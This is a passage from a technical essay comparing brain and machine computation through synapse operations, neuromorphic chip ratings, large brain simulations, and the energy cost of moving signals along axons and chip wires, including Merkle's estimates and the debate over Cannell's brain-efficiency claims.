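Even with a better count of the brain's synapse operations, dividing the machine's rate by the brain's wouldn't show what fraction of a brain the machine amounts to, because the rate doesn't measure how large a network the machine can hold. Hala Point can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of Carlsmith's range, would need about 780 Hala Points, which could together draw about 2 megawatts at 2,600 watts each.

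Hala Point achieves a high rating with a small network because each of its synapses operates far more often than a biological one. Reaching 380 trillion operations per second with 128 billion synapses requires each synapse to operate about 3,000 times per second. Intel presents some of this speed as an advantage, saying the system can run all 1.15 billion neurons 20 times as fast as a human brain. That is useful for some purposes, but a machine can use extra speed to simulate a larger network only if it stores the rest of the network somewhere and fetches it in turn, which brings back the memory problem that neuromorphic designs are meant to avoid.

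The quotient also compares a machine's maximum rate with the brain's rate in use. If Hala Point ran its full network at 20 times the brain's speed, and each synapse received one spike per simulated second, it would carry out 2.6 × 10¹² synapse operations per second, less than 1% of its rating.

### Why ratings differ between chips

SOPS don't represent the same amount of work on different chips either. A TrueNorth neuron has only four weights for its synapses, and the whole effect of a spike arrives at once. Intel's Loihi chip allows weights of variable precision and lets the effect of a spike fade over time, which is closer to what happens at a real synapse. The fading takes little computation if every effect shrinks by the same percentage per time step, because the chip can then add up the effects of all of a neuron's synapses and shrink the total, instead of tracking thousands of effects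 separately. But the fading is then part of the neuron's update, which SOPS don't include, so the time spent on it can give a chip with more realistic synapses a lower rating.

SpiNNaker and its successor SpiNNaker2 run neuron models as software on large arrays of small processors. They have no fixed synapse circuit, so a SOPS figure for them depends on the program as well as the hardware.

Hala Point has a second rating, which ZDNET's *Intel's Hala Point, the world's largest neuromorphic computer, has 1.15 billion neurons* gives as 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, 53 times the synapse figure. The machine's memory can deliver 16 quadrillion bytes per second, less than one byte per operation, so it can't be fetching a new 8-bit weight every time. Either it reuses weights, as a graphics processor does when it handles many requests together, or the total includes operations that it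 skips. The synapse figure leaves 42 bytes per operation and is more suitable for comparison with a brain.

Surveys of chips have their own difficulties. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019) compares idealised circuits with complete chips, though only the complete chips include the auxiliary parts that a working chip needs. Where makers hadn't published an input, the survey calculated it from the throughput they quoted, so the calculated figure can't be used to check that throughput.

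### How NeuroBench counts

A large group of researchers from universities and companies has tried to standardise these measurements. In *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025), they set out one set of tests for algorithms and another for complete hardware. The algorithm tests don't depend on any particular chip, and divide synapse operations into three kinds, which NeuroBench's *Synaptic Operations* defines:

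- *Dense* operations include every connection on every pass, even if the signal or the weight is zero. Hardware that can't skip zeros has to do all of them.
- *Effective multiply-accumulates* leave out the zeros and cover signals that can take many values, as in a conventional network.
- *Effective accumulates* leave out the zeros and cover signals that are either on or off, as in a spiking network. They need only an addition.

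The preprint *NeuroBench* (2023) reports results for conventional and spiking networks on the same tasks. These include recognising spoken keywords in one-second recordings and predicting a monkey's finger movements from activity in its cortex. The last column below is the number of operations in one pass times the number of passes per second.

| Task | Network | Effective operations per pass | Passes per second | Effective operations per second |
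|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Conventional | 7.85 million multiply-accumulates | 1 | 7.85 million |
| Keywords | Spiking | 365,000 accumulates | 200 | 73 million |
| Finger movement | Conventional | 3,836 multiply-accumulates | 250 | 959,000 |
| Finger movement | Spiking | 276 accumulates | 250 | 69,000 |

On keywords, the spiking network used about a twentieth as many operations per pass as the non-spiking one, but it needed 200 passes for each recording and so performed nine times as many operations in total. It was also less accurate, getting 93.5% correct on the original 100 words against 97.1%. On finger movements, the two networks predicted equally well, and the spiking one needed a fourteenth of the operations. Spiking networks can save operations, but the saving depends on the task and on how often the network has to run.

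The same results show how much a rating can depend on whether it counts operations on zeros. The spiking network for finger movements performs 276 effective operations per pass, but 4,900 dense operations, which include those on zeros. A maker who counted dense operations could report about 18 times the rate for the same chip doing the same job.

The share of silent neurons isn't enough to work out the saving. Yik and colleagues found that a conventional network for spotting cars and pedestrians still needed 87% of its dense operations, even though 63% of its neurons' outputs were zero. Some of its layers rescale the outputs before the next multiplication, which turns zeros into other numbers, and the quieter neurons also tended to have fewer connections.

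Yik and colleagues don't count neuron updates, because the work an update takes varies too much between models and circuits. Leaving them out favours networks with few spikes, because neuron updates make up a larger share of a network's work when it carries out fewer synapse operations.

### What memory access does to the savings

An accumulate uses less energy than a multiply-accumulate because it needs no multiplication, but both need data from memory. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) notes that later researchers have found operation counts insufficient for estimating energy use, and describes an extension of NeuroBench for brain–computer interfaces that also counts memory accesses. A multiply-accumulate takes four accesses, three to load numbers and one to store the result. An accumulate takes three, presumably because a spike that is either on or off doesn't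 have to be loaded as a number.

Counting memory accesses can narrow the energy gap between a multiply-accumulate and an accumulate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an addition uses 1 unit of energy, a multiplication with an addition uses 5, and each memory access uses 10. Without memory accesses, a multiply-accumulate uses five times as much energy as an accumulate. With four memory accesses for the multiply-accumulate and three for the accumulate, the totals are 45 and 31 units, a ratio of only about 1.5.

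| Task | Spiking network's energy, arithmetic only | Spiking network's energy, memory included |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1.9 times the conventional network's | 6.4 times |
| Finger movement | 1/69 of the conventional network's | 1/20 |

Counting memory access increases the spiking network's disadvantage on keywords and reduces its advantage on finger movements. Even if memory used all the energy, that advantage would be about 18-fold, and it would come almost entirely from doing fewer operations rather than from avoiding multiplication.

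Real figures depend on where a chip keeps its weights. Accessing memory beside the neuron uses much less energy than accessing a separate memory chip, which is a large part of the case for neuromorphic hardware. The extension also estimates memory accesses from the number of operations instead of measuring them, and a chip that keeps a neuron's running total nearby would need fewer than estimated. But the estimate omits the accesses that spiking networks need to keep every neuron's voltage from one time step to the next. They typically load and store each voltage at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived.

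### Brain simulations as a test

The editorial *Neuroscience, computing, performance, and benchmarks* argues that counting floating-point operations is less meaningful for simulations in which work happens only when there are spikes. One proposal that it describes is to run the same spiking network on neuromorphic and conventional machines and compare how they do. Large brain simulations already provide a rough version of this test. Their usual measure of speed is the real-time factor:

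real-time factor = time the simulation takes ÷ span of brain activity it simulates

A run that takes 65 seconds to simulate one second has a real-time factor of 65. A lower factor is better, and a simulated brain that had to control a robot's body would need a factor of 1 or less. Given the network's size and firing rate, the factor also yields the number of synapse operations that the machine actually achieved:

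SOPS achieved = synapses × firing rate ÷ real-time factor

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) collects figures for earlier runs. The C2 simulator, for example, ran a rat-sized network of 57.76 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each, at an average of 7.2 spikes per second and a real-time factor of 65. Therefore:

57.76 × 10⁶ neurons × 8,000 synapses × 7.2 spikes per second ÷ 65 ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰ SOPS

A real-time factor means little without the firing rate, because lowering the simulated neurons' activity improves the factor. A later C2 run with 1.617 billion neurons was about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average activity, so its factor would be about 643 at one spike per second and over 3,000 at five.

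The number of neurons and synapses also says little about the work involved if the neuron models differ:

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat-sized network, C2 | 58 million | 460 billion | 65 |
| Network on Japan's K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,482 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | up to 32 |
| Human-sized network on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not reported |

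### Detailed neurons on Fugaku

The mouse-cortex simulation has fewer neurons and synapses than the C2 run, but it models each neuron in far more detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes it as a joint project with the Allen Institute, a US research institute that supplied data on mouse cell types and connections. The model covers 86 brain regions. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's team, told GeekWire that each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments. The full machine took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

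If these neurons averaged one spike per second, Fugaku achieved about 8 × 10⁸ SOPS. TrueNorth, by the figures above, reached four times that on 70 milliwatts. Fugaku performs more than 400 quadrillion operations per second, but it scores below a palm-sized chip because SOPS leaves out nearly all the work Fugaku was doing, which was mainly updating the compartments of each neuron.

Counting floating-point operations instead of synapse operations gives a very different impression of how demanding the same run was. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the run sustained 7.31 petaflops on 145,728 of Fugaku's computing nodes. Over 32 seconds, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for each neuron per simulated second. A one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes about 1.2 million per simulated second. Which unit is more informative depends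 on whether the brain's tasks need neurons in such detail.

Fugaku's peak rating would also have been a poor guide to its speed in this run. The 7.31 petaflops are less than 2% of its speed on ordinary dense arithmetic, and less than half of the 16 petaflops it sustains on HPCG, a benchmark for programs limited by how fast data arrives from memory.

### A human-sized network on LineShine

Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine in 2026. They cite a 2024 simulation that used 14,012 graphics processors and had as many neurons but only 47.8 trillion synapses. The neurons in the 2026 simulation are much simpler than those in the mouse cortex. Much like a TrueNorth neuron, each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses some of that total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

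The simulation sustained 24.44 petaflops on 18,432 nodes, which is 1.1% of those nodes' peak and close to LineShine's 22 petaflops on HPCG. The machine clearly had arithmetic capacity to spare. Feng and colleagues identify three other factors that limited the simulation.

The network has to fit in memory, so the full simulation needs at least 4,608 nodes. Together they have about 2,650 terabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse. All 18,432 nodes have about 10,600 terabytes, roughly what Izhikevich would have needed to store his simulated anatomy instead of repeatedly regenerating it.

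Feng and colleagues developed a more systematic form of Izhikevich's trick. They create synapses with a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. When a neuron fires, the program can work out its starting number and generate its synapses again, with the same targets, weights and delays. In a test on 144 nodes with under 1% of the brain's regions, a more compact index alone reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and combining it with this method reduced it to 21.8%.

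The trick works only if the weights never change. Feng and colleagues left learning out of the model because they thought biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across the whole brain. If the synapses could learn, the program would have to store each one's learned weight, which would eliminate much of the saving. Learning therefore increases the memory a brain simulation needs, regardless of how many operations each learning step takes.

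The second limit is how fast the processor can retrieve data from memory. A spike's targets are scattered across memory, and each requires a fetch followed by very little arithmetic. For this reason, Feng and colleagues describe spike delivery within a node as mainly limited by memory. They sped it up by keeping the synapses in the fastest memory and fetching the next one while the processor worked on the current one.

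Communication between nodes is the third. The simulation runs as almost 300,000 processes, each of which sends spikes to an average of about 19,000 others. The average message is 357 bytes long, but the network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages sent individually would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were going the same way. They also used the delay as spikes travel along axons, which averages about 76 time steps in the model, to send spikes across the network while the processors did other work. These changes made the whole program 59 to 262% faster than standard communication methods did.

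Even so, adding processors eventually becomes less efficient. When Feng and colleagues simulated half of the brain on 18,432 nodes instead of 9,216, efficiency fell from 93% to 71% because the nodes no longer had enough computing to do while messages were in transit.

The main stage of the runs took up to 2,930 seconds of computing, but Feng and colleagues don't report how long a period of brain activity that covered. Without that figure, we can't calculate a real-time factor or an achieved rate in SOPS from their results, so we can't compare the speed of the runs with a brain's.

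### Hardware limits and missing data

Memory and communication limit brain simulations on other machines besides LineShine. Modha's *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (2007) listed computation, communication and memory capacity as constraints on a simulation with 8 million neurons. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, which introduces a review of the whole field, names memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, and explicitly excludes raw processing power. LineShine's 1.1% fits that assessment well. FLOPS and SOPS both measure processing power, so neither measures the current bottlenecks.

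However, the field needs more and better experimental data more than it needs better hardware, according to the review's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). The full State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) distinguishes a simulation, which must match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal dynamics. Even a minimal emulation must include nearly all the neurons, different cell types, and an accurate map of the individual synapses.

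Feng and colleagues had no such map for a human brain. They used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each small block of tissue and how strongly to connect the blocks. They drew the weight and delay of each connection at random. They checked the results partly by comparing firing patterns for normal and epileptic conditions in a sample of 5,638 neurons, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and brain scanner signals. The network has about as many synapses as a human brain, but nobody has shown that it can do anything a human brain does.

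## Measuring the distance signals travel per second

The LineShine simulation used only 1.1% of its processors' peak arithmetic speed because data couldn't reach the processors fast enough. Merkle proposed the distance signals travel per second as a unit because the same problem occurs inside single chips. The brain also uses energy to move signals, since a spike has no effect until it reaches the next synapse.

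Signal distance per second is the total distance that all signals travel in a second, regardless of how fast each one moves. Two spikes that each travel 50 millimetres add 100 millimetres to the total, whether they take a hundredth of a second or half a second. By Merkle's figures, a visual signal takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 100 millimetres through the brain, including delays at synapses. A signal in a modern chip's wires would cover that distance in about 40 billionths of a second. The unit doesn't reflect this difference in speed, although a faster wire can carry more signals per second.

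### Merkle's energy calculation

Merkle calculated the most distance that the brain's power supply could support. When a spike passes along an axon, the voltage across the membrane swings and the cell then restores it. A stretch of axon therefore behaves like a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, being discharged and recharged. He worked out the energy for one millimetre of insulated axon as follows:

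1. The bare gap, or node of Ranvier, has a membrane area of about 30 square micrometres. Membrane has a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, so the node's capacitance is 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads.
2. The insulated segment is about 1,000 micrometres long, 500 times the length of the node, but myelin lowers its capacitance per unit area about 250-fold. Its capacitance is therefore twice the node's, or 6 × 10⁻¹³ farads.
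3. Together they have a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads.
4. The inside of a resting axon is at about −60 millivolts. The difference in sodium concentration across the membrane has the effect of another 50 millivolts, which makes 0.11 volts in total.

The energy stored in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage:

½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

This is the energy of one Ranvier operation, or about one millimetre of travel. Merkle took the brain's total power as 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because a significant fraction does no useful computing. Therefore:

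10 watts ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre) = 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres per second

This puts the total distance signals travel at two billion kilometres per second. Merkle called it an upper bound because most of his choices underestimate the energy that spikes use. He assumed small nodes, which store little charge. Thicker insulated axons and axons without insulation use more energy per millimetre, and he left out several other uses of energy. He thought the bound was unlikely to be off by more than a factor of ten.

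The energy that the cell's ion pumps use, one of the omissions, is easy to estimate. Merkle's millimetre of axon holds a charge of about 10⁻¹³ coulombs, equal to that of 620,000 sodium ions. The pumps move three ions per ATP molecule, so they need about 210,000 molecules to pump these ions out. Sandberg's round figures for a spike imply 10⁻¹⁹ joules per molecule, so the pumps use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, four times Merkle's figure. This lowers the bound to 5 × 10¹⁴ millimetres per second.

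### Testing the bound against real axons

Most of the axon in the cortex's grey matter, the layer that holds its cell bodies and synapses, is thinner than Merkle's example and has no insulation. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses a density of 4,000 metres of axon per cubic millimetre of human cortex, with an average diameter of 0.3 micrometres. At that density, the whole cortex contains:

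475,000 cubic millimetres × 4,000 metres = 1.9 × 10⁹ metres

This is 1.9 million kilometres, about five times the distance to the Moon, or 100 millimetres for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons. In Lennie's energy budget, a spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules, about a third of them to travel along the axon. That is about 7.9 million molecules per millimetre, or 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, 160 times Merkle's figure.

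Three factors explain most of the difference. A millimetre of bare axon at this thickness has about ten times the capacitance of a millimetre of Merkle's insulated axon. The pumps add the factor of four calculated above. The third factor, also about four, allows for overlapping sodium and potassium flows, and later measurements reduced it to 1.25. With that correction, a bare cortical axon uses 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre, which is still 50 times Merkle's figure.

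Sandberg quotes a much higher figure of 5 nanojoules per centimetre for axons without insulation, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per millimetre. This figure can't apply to the cortex. The energy is proportional to the axon's surface area, so by Lennie's figures an axon would have to be about 0.2 millimetres thick to use that much, over 600 times the cortical average. If cortical axons did use that much, 10 watts would allow each neuron only about one spike every 100 seconds.

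The actual signal distance is the length of axon multiplied by the firing rate, if each spike travels down every branch. Using the range of firing rates from AI Impacts, the cortex's figure is:

1.9 × 10¹² millimetres × 0.1 spikes per second = 1.9 × 10¹¹ millimetres per second

1.9 × 10¹² millimetres × 2 spikes per second = 3.8 × 10¹² millimetres per second

These totals leave out insulated axons that pass through the white matter, the tissue beneath the cortex that links distant areas, but those axons can't add much. Even if every neuron in the cortex sent an extra branch 100 millimetres through the white matter, the total would only double. The rest of the brain also has axons, and the largest factor that AI Impacts used to scale synapses from the neocortex to the whole brain was 2.3. Doubling the upper figure and multiplying it by 2.3 gives 1.7 × 10¹³ millimetres per second, which is less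 than a hundredth of Merkle's bound.

Merkle's figure is an upper bound, as he said, but it is a poor estimate of what the brain does. To reach it, every millimetre of axon in the cortex would have to carry over 1,000 spikes per second. At Lennie's average rate of 0.16 spikes per second, the cortex's signal distance is about 3 × 10¹¹ millimetres per second, 6,600 times lower than the bound. The higher energy per millimetre accounts for a factor of 160. The remaining factor of about 40 comes from the available power, because Merkle assumed 10 watts and Lennie's budget leaves only about 0.24 watts for sending spikes along these axons.

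White matter provides another check on the energy per millimetre. At Merkle's figure, an extra 100 millimetres of insulated axon per neuron, carrying one spike per second, would use only about 0.01 watts in total. According to *Axons*, a commentary in the journal eLife, glucose measurements suggest that white matter uses a third as much energy as grey matter, which for a 20-watt brain means several watts. The commentary attributes most of this energy use to spikes and to restoring the resting voltage afterwards, but says that white matter's energy use is still poorly understood. Either real insulated axons use far more energy per spike than Merkle calculated, or most of the energy goes on upkeep that depends little on how far spikes travel.

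### How many synapses there are in a millimetre

Merkle wanted to convert the distance signals travel per second into synapse operations, but he couldn't find the average distance between synapses in neuroscience textbooks. He estimated it from the time people take to recognise an image, about 100 milliseconds. If each synapse delays a signal by a millisecond, the signal can pass at most 100 synapses in that time. In the same time it travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That gives about one synapse per millimetre, so he counted each Ranvier operation as one synapse operation.

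This reasoning treats a maximum as an estimate. A signal that passed only ten synapses would give one synapse every 10 millimetres. The bigger problem is that he counted only the synapses along a single path, while nearly all of the thousands of synapses that a spike reaches lie on other branches of the axon.

Lennie's densities give the spacing directly:

7 × 10⁸ synapses per cubic millimetre ÷ 4 × 10⁶ millimetres of axon per cubic millimetre = 175 synapses per millimetre

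The more recent microscope counts of 0.33 to 0.52 synapses per cubic micrometre give 83 to 130 synapses per millimetre of axon. By any of these estimates, a spike that travels a millimetre in the grey matter produces roughly 100 synapse operations. A spike that travels the same distance along an insulated stretch of axon produces almost none, because insulated stretches make hardly any synapses. A Ranvier operation is a particularly bad stand-in for a synapse operation because it takes place, by definition, on an insulated axon.

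Merkle noted that his energy bound came out only slightly below his direct estimate of 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. With 175 synapses per millimetre, the bound becomes 3.5 × 10¹⁷, which is 35 times the direct estimate. The two figures agreed because he overestimated the distance and underestimated the number of synapses along it. If we use Lennie's firing rate instead of the energy bound, we get:

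3 × 10¹¹ millimetres per second × 175 synapses per millimetre ≈ 5 × 10¹³ synapse operations per second

This figure falls inside Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, but it uses the same kinds of synapse count and firing rate, so it doesn't independently support that range. Within grey matter, signal distance is the number of synapse operations divided by a roughly constant density. Signal distance adds information only where the density differs, such as in white matter or between a brain and a machine.

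### How much of the brain's energy goes on communication

Distance is a good measure of the brain's scarcest resource only if the brain uses most of its energy to send signals. Levy and Calvert (2021) conclude that it does in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They estimate that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, as does their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*. Both figures are measured in ATP, while the familiar 20 watts is the energy of the glucose available to the whole brain.

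Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, explains how Levy and Calvert separated communication from computation. Communication carries information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation turns an input into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as making a small estimate or prediction from its inputs, which it encodes in the time between its spikes. They count making the estimate as computation and the spikes that deliver it as communication. Earlier budgets, such as Attwell and Laughlin's (2001) *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, divided energy use among processes in the cell, so nobody could use them to find the ratio of communication energy to computation energy.

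The ratio of computation energy to communication energy depends heavily on what is counted as each. Sandberg reports a round-number calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who assumed 10¹¹ spikes per second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules each and 10¹⁵ synaptic transmissions per second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules each. Spikes and synapses then use 10 watts apiece. In Lennie's budget, currents in the receiving neurons take 52% of a spike's energy and the trip along the axon takes 33%. Computation therefore uses more if all of the energy for those currents counts as computation and only the axon's share counts as communication.

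Levy himself has published very different ratios. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) put the boundary between computation and communication inside the neuron and attributed 99.998% of the energy to communication, a ratio of 50,000 to one. An earlier draft of Levy and Calvert's paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), estimated 0.2 watts for computation and over 20 times as much for communication. The final version halved the estimate for computation and raised the ratio to 35. A forecaster who works in orders of magnitude can mostly ignore that revision, but not the gap between 35 and Lennie's roughly even split.

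The definition doesn't explain all of that gap. Lennie's budget leaves about 0.65 watts for all the ion movements that spikes cause, including those at synapses. Levy and Calvert's 3.5 watts for communication is over five times as much, so it must include more spikes, more energy per spike, or energy uses such as upkeep that Lennie listed separately. If it includes upkeep, much of the energy would depend on how much axon the brain has rather than on how far its spikes travel, and a quiet axon would use almost as much energy as a busy one.

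Levy and Calvert use their division of energy to explain why neurons have so many synapses. If sending a spike takes a lot of energy, the spike should carry a conclusion drawn from a lot of input. But each extra input also uses energy, so some number of inputs gives the most information per joule. Their two predictions of how many synaptic transmissions it takes to fire a neuron are 2,500 and 2,000. These are close, which is some evidence that their way of dividing energy reflects something real about neurons, though it doesn't directly test the figure of 35.

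### Wires in chips

A chip's signal distance is measured in bit-millimetres, where moving one bit by one millimetre counts as one. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, published figures in 2022 that allow a calculation like Merkle's. Moving two 32-bit numbers one millimetre across a chip takes 1.9 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). Therefore:

1.9 × 10⁻¹² joules ÷ 64 bits ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit-millimetre

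One watt can then support about 3.4 × 10¹³ bit-millimetres per second. The table compares wires and axons at the same 10 watts, assuming all of it goes into moving signals.

| Signal path | Joules per millimetre | Millimetres per second on 10 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated axon, Merkle | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Insulated axon, with pumps included | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bare cortical axon, Lennie | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
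| Bare cortical axon, newer sodium figure | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Wire in a chip, one bit | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

A chip's wires use six times as much energy per millimetre as Merkle calculated for an axon, but only about a tenth as much as the bare axons that fill the cortex. This comparison counts each spike as one bit, which may be wrong by several times. Levy and Calvert's 2020 draft gives a neuron's information rate as more than 7 bits per second at times. If such a neuron fired once per second, each spike would carry about 7 bits, and the brain's figure in bit-millimetres would be seven times as high.

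A processor that draws 1,000 watts could move data 3.4 × 10¹⁶ bit-millimetres per second if it did nothing else. This is at least 2,000 times the brain's actual signal distance, even with the allowances for white matter and the rest of the brain. Few people would conclude that such a chip is equivalent to 2,000 brains. It has to move data so much because it stores most of them far from where it uses them.

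Arithmetic now takes far less energy than moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites Dally's figures of 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from main memory, about 64,000 times as much. Moving the numbers one millimetre takes 95 times as much energy as adding them. Distance also accounts for most of the energy used in reading from a large memory on the chip. Fetching 64 bits from 256 megabytes takes 58 picojoules, of which 57.4 are used to move signals across 15 millimetres and back.

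The gap is much smaller on a general-purpose processor, because its overheads raise the energy of an addition from 20 femtojoules to 80 picojoules. A memory access then takes only about 15 times as much energy as an addition. Distance therefore dominates energy use mainly on specialised chips, such as AI accelerators, that have removed most of this overhead.

### Models of computation that charge for distance

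Programmers usually compare algorithms by counting steps, and the standard theoretical models count every step equally. The best-known model for parallel machines is the PRAM, in which many processors share one memory and can reach any part of it equally quickly. Dally argued in 2022 that such models are no longer good enough. He proposed giving every processor and memory a location, counting an arithmetic operation as one unit, and counting a memory access in proportion to the distance between the processor and the memory.

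One of his examples is adding up a large table of numbers spread over 16 chips with 256 cores each. Each core can add the numbers in its own memory and pass on a single subtotal, or the program can scatter the work at random. The two methods are equally efficient under the PRAM model, but scattering the work uses hundreds of times as much energy.

Doing more arithmetic can also save energy when it avoids moving data. A program training a neural network needs each layer's results again later. Writing a result to a separate memory chip and reading it back takes 640 picojoules, while recalculating it takes 0.16 picojoules per input. With 256 inputs, recalculating uses about a sixteenth of the energy. Measured in FLOPS, the program that recalculates would look more demanding, even though it uses less energy.

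Uzi Vishkin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replied that the PRAM's simplicity is worth keeping. He argued that the biggest problem with parallel machines is that too few people can program them, and that asking programmers to track distances would make this worse. He wanted compilers and hardware to handle location instead. His group built a machine on this principle, and he reports that nearly a thousand students at one high school learned to program it. Vishkin accepted Dally's model for specialised routines and accelerators, and his objection does not affect Dally's energy measurements.

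*The spatial computer* (Gianinazzi, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2022) develops a fuller theory that measures the resources a program uses mainly by distance. Its model is a square grid of processors, each with a small memory. A message's distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows it crosses, and a program's "energy" is the total distance travelled by all its messages. This is the same quantity as Merkle's, except that it is a total rather than a rate per second.

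Sorting a large set of numbers can move data much farther in total than finding their median. If n numbers sit on a grid with √n processors along each side, sorting may send many of them most of the way across, about √n steps each, so the total distance grows as n × √n. Finding the median takes a total distance proportional only to n, because a program can use small samples to narrow down the answer without rearranging all the numbers. For a million numbers, n × √n is a thousand times n, although the exact totals also depend on constants that the theory leaves out.

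*Low-Depth Spatial Tree Algorithms* (2024) reports that a grid can imitate a PRAM, a model that ignores distance, using energy that grows as p × (√p + √m) per step, where p is the number of processors and m is the number of memory cells. With 10,000 processors and a million memory cells, that expression equals 11 million for a step that the PRAM counts as 10,000 operations.

A forecaster can also account for distance without using it as the unit. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates the most floating-point operations per joule that conventional chips could ever perform, and extends earlier estimates of this kind by including the energy lost in wires. The unit still describes work done, and distance affects the estimate through that lost energy.

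### Cannell's claim about physical limits

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell used wiring energy to argue that the brain is close to what physics allows. If he is right, a machine that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room for improvement. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a thread that offered money for serious reviews of his technical claims, he summarized his view that the brain is near the best available trade-off between size, speed, heat and energy for a practical 10-watt computer.

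The argument treats a wire as a row of tiny computers, each a few nanometres long, that copy their input to their neighbour. Each copy erases the previous state, and erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If each computer is one nanometre long, a millimetre of wire contains a million of them, so sending a bit along it takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Merkle's figure for an insulated axon is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which looks close to this physical limit.

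Most of the cortex's axon isn't insulated, however, and the bare axons in the table use 80 to 260 times the minimum energy. Cannell also holds that fast, reliable signals need a substantial multiple of that minimum. A multiple of 50 would raise the limit to 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre, within a factor of two of the lower figure for bare axons. How close the brain is to the limit therefore depends on how large a multiple reliability requires, and on whether a wire has to use the minimum energy for every nanometre of its length.

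Several critics denied that it does. A wire can spread its charge along its whole length, so there is no need to add an electron to every tiny segment. One critic pointed to Ethernet, which can send 10 gigabits per second in each direction along 100 metres of copper cable, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit-millimetre, at least 30 times below the limit with the multiple of 50.

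Cannell replied that thicker wires can use less energy but take up more space, and he came to regret calling his limits "fundamental". He also pointed out that his model predicts the capacitance of ordinary chip wires, and considered the chance of a coincidence negligible. A good match would show that the model describes present-day wires well, but not that better wires are impossible. His claim still holds as a trade-off for wires packed as densely as those in a brain or chip. This is useful because wires as thick as Ethernet cable would make a brain too large to fit in a skull.

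Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a different objection. One spike at a synapse releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules and lets thousands of ions through the membrane, and the cell has to move them all back. He didn't see how a process with so many irreversible steps could be within a factor of 1,000 of the physical limit. Cannell answered that a synapse does far more than pass on one bit. It stores a weight, applies it to the signal and updates it, and an analog device needs many charge carriers to do this precisely in a noisy environment. He estimated that the brain's wiring uses perhaps one watt. Yudkowsky replied that none of this explained why the job needs thousands of molecules.

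They disagree mainly about how much work to credit to a synapse, which is also why the conversion factors for synapse operations differ so much. Published estimates of the brain's distance from the limit vary even more. Levy and Calvert find a neuron's computation about 10⁸ times less efficient than the ideal. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a factor of 1.26, but it credits the brain with up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits. With Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same method would give a factor of about 7,900.

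Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, questioned whether the answer matters. He argued that even a computer using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage, and that the world would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity to run them. Cannell agreed that the supply of graphics processors was the tighter limit at the time, but thought energy efficiency was extremely important for robots. If Byrnes is right, neither energy nor signal distance measures the resource that data centres would run out of first.

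### Distance is a cost

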